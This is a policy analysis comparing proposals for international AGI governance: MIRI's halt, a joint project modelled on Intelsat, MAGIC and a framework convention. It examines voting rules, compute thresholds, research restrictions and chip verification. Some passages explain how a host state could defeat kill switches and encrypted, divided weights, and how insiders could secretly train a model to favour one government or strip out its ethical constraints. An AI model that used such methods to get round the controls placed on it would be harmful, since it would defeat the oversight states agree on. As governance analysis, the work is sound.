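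Nothing restrains the United States and China when they agree, either. The council may invite other countries to its debates, and Scher and colleagues expect it to admit some that have power over AI development. Until it does, the two countries could raise the thresholds without any other party having a vote.

Abecassis and colleagues write for countries they call "bridge powers", which have good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. These countries are already far behind. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China.

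Pooling resources would help because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computer cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. The European Union has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including funding for five sites that should each have over 100,000 chips by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also count 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China.

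These numbers are less encouraging than they look. The 87 include people who grew up in a middle power and now work for an American company, so the figure measures whom a partnership might persuade to move. The cost projection assumes that past growth rates will continue, but Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite Amodei's forecast that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The blueprint proposes that the partnership bet on new methods and reliability instead of matching that scale, which might work but is hard to plan around. The blueprint also assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips. American companies sell most of these, so the US government could stop the project by refusing export licences.

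The blueprint is also incomplete as a control regime, because it adds another developer to the race and puts no limits on the existing leaders. It may be most useful as a first step toward one. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, since together they could bargain harder and check American power more effectively. Such a coalition would have more to bargain with if it were already a working partnership with its own models.

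Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, focus on legitimacy. They propose a framework convention, a treaty in which countries first agree on aims and principles, then negotiate specific commitments in separate protocols. The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and sort AI systems into four tiers. The safest would need no common rules, the next tier would need licences, a third would be legal only inside a joint international laboratory, and the most dangerous would be banned until safeguards improved. A core group could start at once under principles that countries outside it had also accepted, a mandate that the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would lack.

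Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open who belongs to the core group, where the laboratory would be located and how the political council would vote. They also want every decision about risks to all of humanity to be made through a "globally representative process", which a core group can't provide. The UN climate convention, one of their models, shows the danger of putting off the voting rules. Its members have never agreed on voting rules for most decisions, so they proceed by consensus, and a few determined governments can hold up the rest.

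### Intelsat for AGI

Of the four proposals, Forethought's gives the most detail on how to share power with a dominant member. Five of its nine founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are essential to the chip industry. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Germany makes their optics. Japan supplies materials and equipment, and South Korea makes memory chips. China could join later but is not a founder, because the proposal presumes that the United States would refuse.

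Taiwan is not a founder either, although its company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips. The proposal leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could still buy equity under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for supplying chips. Leaving Taiwan out weakens the American allies, because their main power over Washington is supposed to come from the chip supply chain, and its most important factories would be in a country outside the founding group. The United States could also make its own deal with Taiwan, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a chip partnership between them that is already deepening.

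The nearest existing group is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the United States and eight partners formed it in December 2025, with Taiwan, the European Union and Canada as guests. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists its members as of June 2026, including seven of Forethought's nine proposed founders, all except Canada and New Zealand. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, agreed to treat the protection of these supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Their declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)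 reports. Most of the proposed founders therefore already meet to discuss chips, but their agreements cover supply and security and do not limit the AI that members may build.

Under Forethought's plan, the founders would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's permission to train frontier models above a compute threshold outside it. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it stayed far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which the plan accepts in exchange for more control over when development stops and starts. MIRI would reject that trade.

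Three safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries could shut the data centres down with kill switches. The model weights would be encrypted, with each founder holding a part, so unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The whole arrangement would be interim.

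The author thinks the United States might accept the plan because the country would largely control the resulting monopoly on AGI. Its partners would share the cost, and he expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. They would also give the project priority for advanced chips and let their researchers work on it. American researchers who would hesitate to work for a national project might join an international one and accept its strict security.

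If these benefits were not enough, the partners could threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. The author admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that whoever builds AGI first could leave them powerless. He also argues that the threats don't need to be very credible, because the partners ask for so little.

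The United States might join because it would keep control of most decisions, but that control is also the plan's main weakness, because membership might not restrain the country much. The author is tentative about the plan. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual project.

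### Counting the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. Out of 100 points, the United States would hold 52 and the other eight founders 15 together. Another 10 would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 in stages to later members, including companies, which would not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

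Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. These include which company builds the AI, what values it follows, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights, how to punish violations and whether to amend the treaty. If all the equity carries votes, the United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. It can block any decision, because everyone else together has only 48%. To block the United States, the others would need more than a third of all votes, or about 70% of those it doesn't hold, and the eight allies have only 15%.

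In his summary of the plan, the author adds a second condition that would protect the allies. Two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. His draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States could get the 14.7 points it needs from the 23 that later members buy, without the consent of any ally. A country that had joined mainly to buy advanced chips might be easier to persuade than Germany or Japan.

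The draft also leaves open which points count towards the total. It gives companies no votes but doesn't specify whether two thirds means two thirds of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes. It also doesn't specify whether unsold equity counts, or whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10 points. They probably can't, because the draft lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. The table shows the results if only voting equity counts.

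| Which equity votes | Points in the total | American share | Further points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except 22 points that companies hold | 78 | 66.7% | 0 |
| All except the reserved 10 and 12 points that companies hold | 78 | 66.7% | 0 |
| All except the unsold 23, on the opening day | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
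| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

The United States could therefore start with two thirds of the votes and keep that share until other countries had bought more than one point. If companies bought most of the equity on sale, it might never fall below two thirds. American technology companies are among the most likely buyers, since the draft invites those worth more than a trillion dollars.

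Under another reading, the same wording could give almost every ally a veto instead of giving the United States sole control. This happens if two thirds means two thirds of all equity, companies have bought all 23 points, and the reserved 10 carry no votes. The founders then hold the only 67 votes and a major decision needs 66.7, so any ally with more than a third of a point could veto it.

The draft is rough, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong, but these faults matter because amending the treaty is a major decision. Once the United States reached two thirds, it could legally remove the kill switches and every other limit on its power. The simplest fix is to restore the requirement that six founders agree and apply it to amendments too.

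### The original Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that inspired the plan, solved this drafting problem in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning a network that would probably have served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a public mandate, to set up a global system with other nations.

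American officials kept the United Nations out of the talks because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote each. European governments considered building a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained as a bloc instead. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

Votes depended on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States just over 60%. Each newcomer reduced everyone's share, but the newcomers' combined votes were capped at 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these questions, such as budgets and launches, the points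 needed from other members fell to 8.5 if there was no agreement after 60 days, so Europe could delay a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

An "American votes plus 12.5" rule is safer for the allies than a two-thirds rule, because it requires other members' consent however large the American share becomes. Forethought's later draft for AGI would have avoided several problems by copying this rule.

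The United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms in return for favourable interim ones. Talks opened in Washington in February 1969, when Intelsat had 67 members, according to Comsat (1969). The permanent terms, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, gave every country one vote in a new assembly and took management of the system away from Comsat. The American share kept falling, and in 1996 the GAO, the US government's audit office, put Comsat's stake at 19%, still the largest. Members privatised the organisation in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business.

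The Soviet Union launched an alternative, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, partly because Soviet technology lagged. A former Intelsat official, writing for COMARA (2025), recalls seeing early Soviet satellites in a Russian museum that looked like clunky "washing machines", well behind the American models that Intelsat bought. The Soviet government also had less need for an international network, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic.

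Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant United States can accept limits and later give up power as it promised, but the circumstances may not recur with AGI. Everyone expected European technology to catch up, so American negotiators knew that their position would weaken anyway. They cared most about a few early choices, above all the type of satellite, and had made them before 1969. They also needed other countries to provide ground stations and radio frequencies.

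Above all, satellites did not give the leading country decisive power over its partners, since controlling most of the world's satellite telephone calls would not have enabled it to defeat France or Japan. Members that disliked the terms could build their own domestic and regional systems, as many did in the 1970s and 1980s. If AGI gives its owner overwhelming economic and military strength, the owner's partners will not have that alternative.

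The timing of the permanent terms makes this worse. Under Forethought's draft treaty, renegotiation could come as late as five years after AGI arrives, when the country in control may least need its partners' consent. Forethought acknowledges in its 2025 history that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. It also leaves open whether any mechanism could bind a member with a decisive strategic advantage. A safer treaty would require members to agree on permanent terms before AGI, perhaps once AI can do a set share of AI research. But the interim terms appeal to the United States because they last, so replacing them earlier would make the treaty less attractive to it.

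The allies start with more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. Comsat needed no foreign technology, whereas American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. This advantage shrinks as the United States builds its own chip industry, and it may disappear once the country owns enough chips to develop AGI. The allies should therefore insist on firm limits at the founding rather than count on winning them later.

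Whether the Intelsat analogy fails depends on what AGI does. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists "Not much" as one possible outcome, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The leader's advantage would then fade as it did with satellites, and Intelsat would be a reasonable guide, but a founding treaty also has to work under the other outcomes.

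### If the host country seizes the project

If the project succeeded and the American government sent troops or federal agents into the data centres on its territory, the allies would have to rely on the kill switches and the divided weights. Both are weaker against the host country than they first appear.

The divided weights are secure while nobody is using the model. The proposed method is Shamir's secret sharing. A computer chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the encryption key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial, so any six founders can recover the key. Five points leave every possible key equally likely, so five founders working together learn nothing about it. Six other founders could therefore unlock the model without the United States, which Washington may not have considered when it signs.

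But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and during training it changes them constantly. The project's most valuable model would therefore be in the memory of thousands of chips, in usable form, for months. If those chips were in Texas, American engineers could try to copy the weights from the machines or just keep the machines running. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which would make copying harder. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better hardware security will eventually stop a host from exploiting physical access, but for now they advise their partnership to minimise its use of computers in non-member countries. Scher and colleagues likewise consider remote technical checks immature and want inspectors at the sites where the chips are.

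Kill switches have a similar weakness. If a switch works by sending a command to the data centre, the host can cut the cable first. A better switch would use chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission from the founders, so that cutting the cable would shut the data centre down. The host could still try to remove the mechanism, with help from the American companies that designed the chips, but that would take time. The value of the safeguard depends on how much time, and nobody has shown whether it would be days or months.

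The switches also create a danger. The plan doesn't specify whether one government could use its switch alone. If it could, an enemy could stop the project by hacking or bribing only one of the nine governments. If each government independently had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its switch or using it rashly, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real seizure.

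The author doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. As a fallback, he proposes that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would be easier for the United States to accept because no other country could destroy its share. But after a seizure, the United States would keep its own chips, probably about half of the total, and perhaps the weights as well. The allies could only destroy their own chips, which would leave them with nothing.

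A government might not need to seize a building. The company that built the AI would probably be American, and its staff would know how to build another. American law could compel them to cooperate, or the staff could secretly train the model to favour their own government. The draft treaty tries to prevent this with a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. Other founders could enforce the rule only if their own experts helped to train and test the model. Even then, whoever took the weights could retrain the model to remove its ethical constraints.

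The allies could make a seizure less rewarding by dividing the model. If half of its layers ran on American chips and half on chips abroad, the American sites would never hold a complete copy. Training would be slower, because data would have to cross borders at every step, and a slower project might lose its lead. The allies could also station their own engineers at every site to give early warning of a seizure. They could agree in advance to stop supplying lithography machines and parts if the host broke the treaty, but that threat would have little immediate effect, since the chips already in place would keep working for years. MIRI's agreement largely avoids the problem, because it would leave no superintelligence for a host to seize, but the United States and China would still have the chips needed to build one.

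## Setting limits on what members may develop

MIRI's draft agreement requires a laboratory to get permission for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI requires no permission below 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a hundred thousand times higher. The thresholds differ because MIRI wants to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, while Forethought wants to reserve the last steps to AGI for a joint project and leave most other development to companies.

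### A halt, a monopoly and a permit

Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors from either country could refuse. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Their owners could keep running these models but could not improve them much.

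A hobbyist would not cross the lower threshold of 10²² operations by accident, because reaching it takes around a week on sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper threshold, if the regime's technical body supervises it.

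Under MAGIC, the 2023 proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, members would forbid the training of advanced AI everywhere except in one highly secure joint facility. They would also require cloud-computing companies to refuse large training runs, though the proposal sets no numerical limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead, because a single site might stifle new ideas. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal outside these facilities.

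The facility's task of finding safer ways to build AI creates a risk. Its researchers might learn to get the same ability from a much smaller opaque model. If that method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the facility to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

Intelsat for AGI requires members to get the project's approval before training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the compute of GPT-4. They must also accept oversight to verify that the training does not give the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Forethought focuses on this ability because it could let one developer suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

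The test may be very hard to pass. A model that programs well can already do much of the work of AI research, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. A company could hardly show that a commercially useful model above the threshold lacked this ability. Depending on how strictly the project interpreted "meaningfully", the permit requirement could amount to a ban or restrict very little.

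### Why a fixed threshold decays

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *k* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*k*^*t* after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use *k* = 3. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins, which puts it at the edge of the ban, would then need only 10²² after ln 100/ln 3 years, or about 4.2. Soon afterwards, a developer could build it in a run it did not have to report.

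To hold capability constant, the regime would have to divide each of its thresholds by three every year. MIRI's limit on the chips that anyone may keep together without monitoring, for example, starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s. It would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

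The threefold figure is very uncertain. The 2024 study behind it, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a range of about 2 to 22 months for how long the compute requirement takes to halve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (slow end of the range) | 22 months | 12.2 years | 18.3 years |
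| 3-fold (MIRI's figure) | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 9-fold (twice MIRI's pace) | 3.8 months | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 64-fold (fast end of the range) | 2 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

One reason to expect slower decay is that many improvements work best in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real techniques behave like this, gains measured at the frontier will not fully carry over to a run of 10²² FLOP, and it will take longer before a banned model can be trained with compute below the lower threshold.

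On the other hand, progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A regime that lowered its thresholds on a fixed schedule could not respond to another such invention until after someone had used it.

The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, but it is a poor guide to how fast a training threshold loses its effectiveness, because price depends on chips, electricity and competition as well as algorithms. A developer can even lower the price by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer can match a bigger one and costs less to run.

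### Whether the decline has sped up

New figures show faster improvement in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives results for 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

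That does not mean the compute needed for a given capability is falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the trend line does not separate that effect from gains in efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the steep part of the line reflects OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten.

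OpenAI's history fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. If so, two models with very different loss could be closer in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does find an earlier acceleration, with the best score on its index rising 90% faster from April 2024, around the time reasoning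 models appeared. Neither source shows how much compute a given capability requires.

Anthropic's record is more useful because it lets us roughly separate the effect of compute from everything else. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, while its training compute has not grown any faster than before. The extra progress must therefore have come largely from getting more out of each operation.

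A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. Together, these equal a 12-fold yearly increase in compute. Doubling the pace of progress would square that, to 144-fold. If compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year, and a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²² after 1.3 years. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same reduction would take 2.5 years.

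The fourfold growth is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that measured capability rises steadily with this combined quantity. METR and Anthropic researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the underlying evidence. But a designer who counts on 4.2 years is probably optimistic.

### Limiting something other than training compute

A compute threshold also misses progress that happens after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to inference, the computation a trained model does when it answers. MIRI's definition of training excludes inference, though it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

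This omission was defensible in August 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by being used, but added that the rules would have to cover use as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI development. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this point has arrived or is near. A halt agreed now would therefore have to restrict how companies use models they already own, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and much harder to check.

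Another possibility is to limit a model's loss. Pachocki wants developers to compare their results and use them to set shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Such a limit does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it still applies to a developer that reaches it with a third of the usual compute.

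Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve and wants to work on shared measures. But he warns that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their problem-solving and programming. Mowshowitz adds that the results depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into pieces, so companies' scores are hard to compare. A developer could also make a model look weaker by training it without the kind of text used in the test.

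Loss limits would also be hard to verify between rival states. An inspector can estimate training compute from chips and electricity, but has to run the model to measure its loss. Loss limits may therefore suit companies that already share data with one another, while a treaty between the United States and China would still need compute thresholds. The treaty could use loss as a second trigger for models that inspectors are allowed to test.

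### Restricting research

AI capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so a cap on compute alone still lets capability rise as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore propose restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Their restrictions would also cover methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and how they are made.

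An international office would classify each restricted research topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary. They think the restrictions would burden few people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to such research.

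The limits could still hold back a lot of science. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robotics, as long as it does not advance general abilities. But researchers often don't know in advance whether their work will do so. The inventors of the transformer presented it in 2017 mainly as a better method for machine translation, and an official applying MIRI's exception at the time might well have approved it. The ban on better AI chips would also affect other products, because the same factories use similar processes to make processors for phones and ordinary computers.

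The draft's restrictions are also vague. It restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, and lets the office define those terms. Researchers could ask for a ruling, but many would probably avoid the area altogether. Officials would also gain wide discretion over what scientists may study, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more.

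Past attempts to restrict research and technical information have had mixed results. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. The United States also applied its weapons export rules to encryption software until 1996, but strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Biologists were more successful in 1975, when they agreed at a conference at Asilomar in California to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. They were a small community and had chosen the limits themselves.

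A halt would also mean losing whatever benefits better general-purpose AI would have brought, including in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this and would keep existing models and specialised systems in use. Whether the loss is justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who shares MIRI's expectation of extinction will consider the loss small, but it will seem enormous to anyone who thinks ordinary safety work will succeed.

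A founding group that rejects research limits can still use compute thresholds, but it should regard them as temporary. Based on the figures above, they might remain effective for one to four years. That could be enough time to negotiate something better or to test a new generation of models, but it is far too short for the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind.

### When the limits would relax

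Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt but specify none in detail. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power first. The American and Chinese members of the council must both consent to lifting the halt, so either government could keep it in place after the other was satisfied.

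MAGIC would gradually relax its limits inside the facility. Its researchers would start from models at about GPT-4's level and try to build systems that were equally capable and provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move slowly to more capable ones. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The order of steps is clearer than in MIRI's conditions, but the test is very demanding because nobody can yet prove that a large modern model is safe. MAGIC could easily end up keeping AI capabilities at their 2023 level.

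Intelsat for AGI describes an organisation that expects to keep developing AI. Its members would adopt a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures, by two thirds of the votes. The organisation could raise or lower the compute threshold for outsiders as it learns more. The draft does not list changes to this threshold among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently make them with its own 52% of the votes.

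The proposals risk different errors. The MIRI and MAGIC proposals could keep useful AI from people for years after it had become safe. Forethought's project could decide to continue development because its members had invested heavily and feared that a rival was close.

### What the United States has adopted or debated

The United States, which nearly every plan needs as a founder, has no comparable limits. Its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its message to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and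 police yourselves."

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Even if it does, the audits would show whether a company follows its procedures but would not limit what it trains.

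The word "superintelligence" could cause confusion in a negotiation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". If American officials call all AI by that name, a treaty that bans superintelligence will need to define it carefully. MIRI's draft defines it as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

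Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
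- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles the permit in Intelsat for AGI but applies later, at release. A company could train a model and use it internally for months before seeking approval, and AI speeds up AI research through such internal use. The SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of progress is the closest American counterpart to an international limit, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, the length of task that models can complete would increase 32-fold at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

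Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next also limits pace. Better algorithms don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. Its strength depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". A 90-day wait allows about four steps a year in which each model helps build its successor, and a 60-day wait allows about six. If a step means one doubling of task length, both limits are above the present pace of 3.3 doublings a year, so the wait would mainly matter if progress suddenly accelerated. If a step means a smaller improvement, the wait would start to limit progress sooner.

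The founders can't extend controls to other countries if the United States, their leader, doesn't have those controls itself. A government asked to stop its laboratories at 10²⁴ FLOP, or even to seek a permit at 10²⁷, would want to know why American companies could train whatever they liked. The domestic law can follow the treaty. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the act applying it to American companies the next year. But that gap was short, and American negotiators could point out that their country was already destroying its chemical weapons. On AI, they would have to offer a limit that Congress has not passed and that the president has so far left to the companies.

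## Checking that members keep to the limits

A government can't see a foreign training run from outside, so it has to check the chips that could carry one out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors locate the chips, find out what they have been used for, and check whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. They think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice if they had the political will, but most of the technical tools need years of research. Until those tools are ready, inspectors would have to visit the buildings that house the chips.

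| Step | What inspectors observe | What they can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Small sites and deliberately hidden ones | Methods exist; nobody has attempted a full count |
| Track new chips | Factory output, shipments, location signals | Chips from factories that refuse inspection | Factory inspection has precedents; location signals are new |
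| Monitor large clusters | Chip counts, cameras, seals | Clusters that nobody declared | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Data traffic, samples of declared work | Forbidden work that resembles permitted work | Research and early demonstrations |
| Check research limits | Interviews, job changes, whistleblowers' reports | Small groups working on ordinary computers | Long used for weapons, untested on AI |

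### Finding the chips that already exist

Paper records are the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has matched only 15% of all chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites. Governments could do better because they can compel sellers to hand over their records. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Many of these could be smuggled chips, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

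Satellites can help find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its test images but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres, which use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

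These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate of what satellites can find depends on a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably find more.

An AI inspectorate would need access to undeclared sites from the start, a need the IAEA discovered in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the reactors Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings of the same complex. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites.

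### Following new chips from the factory

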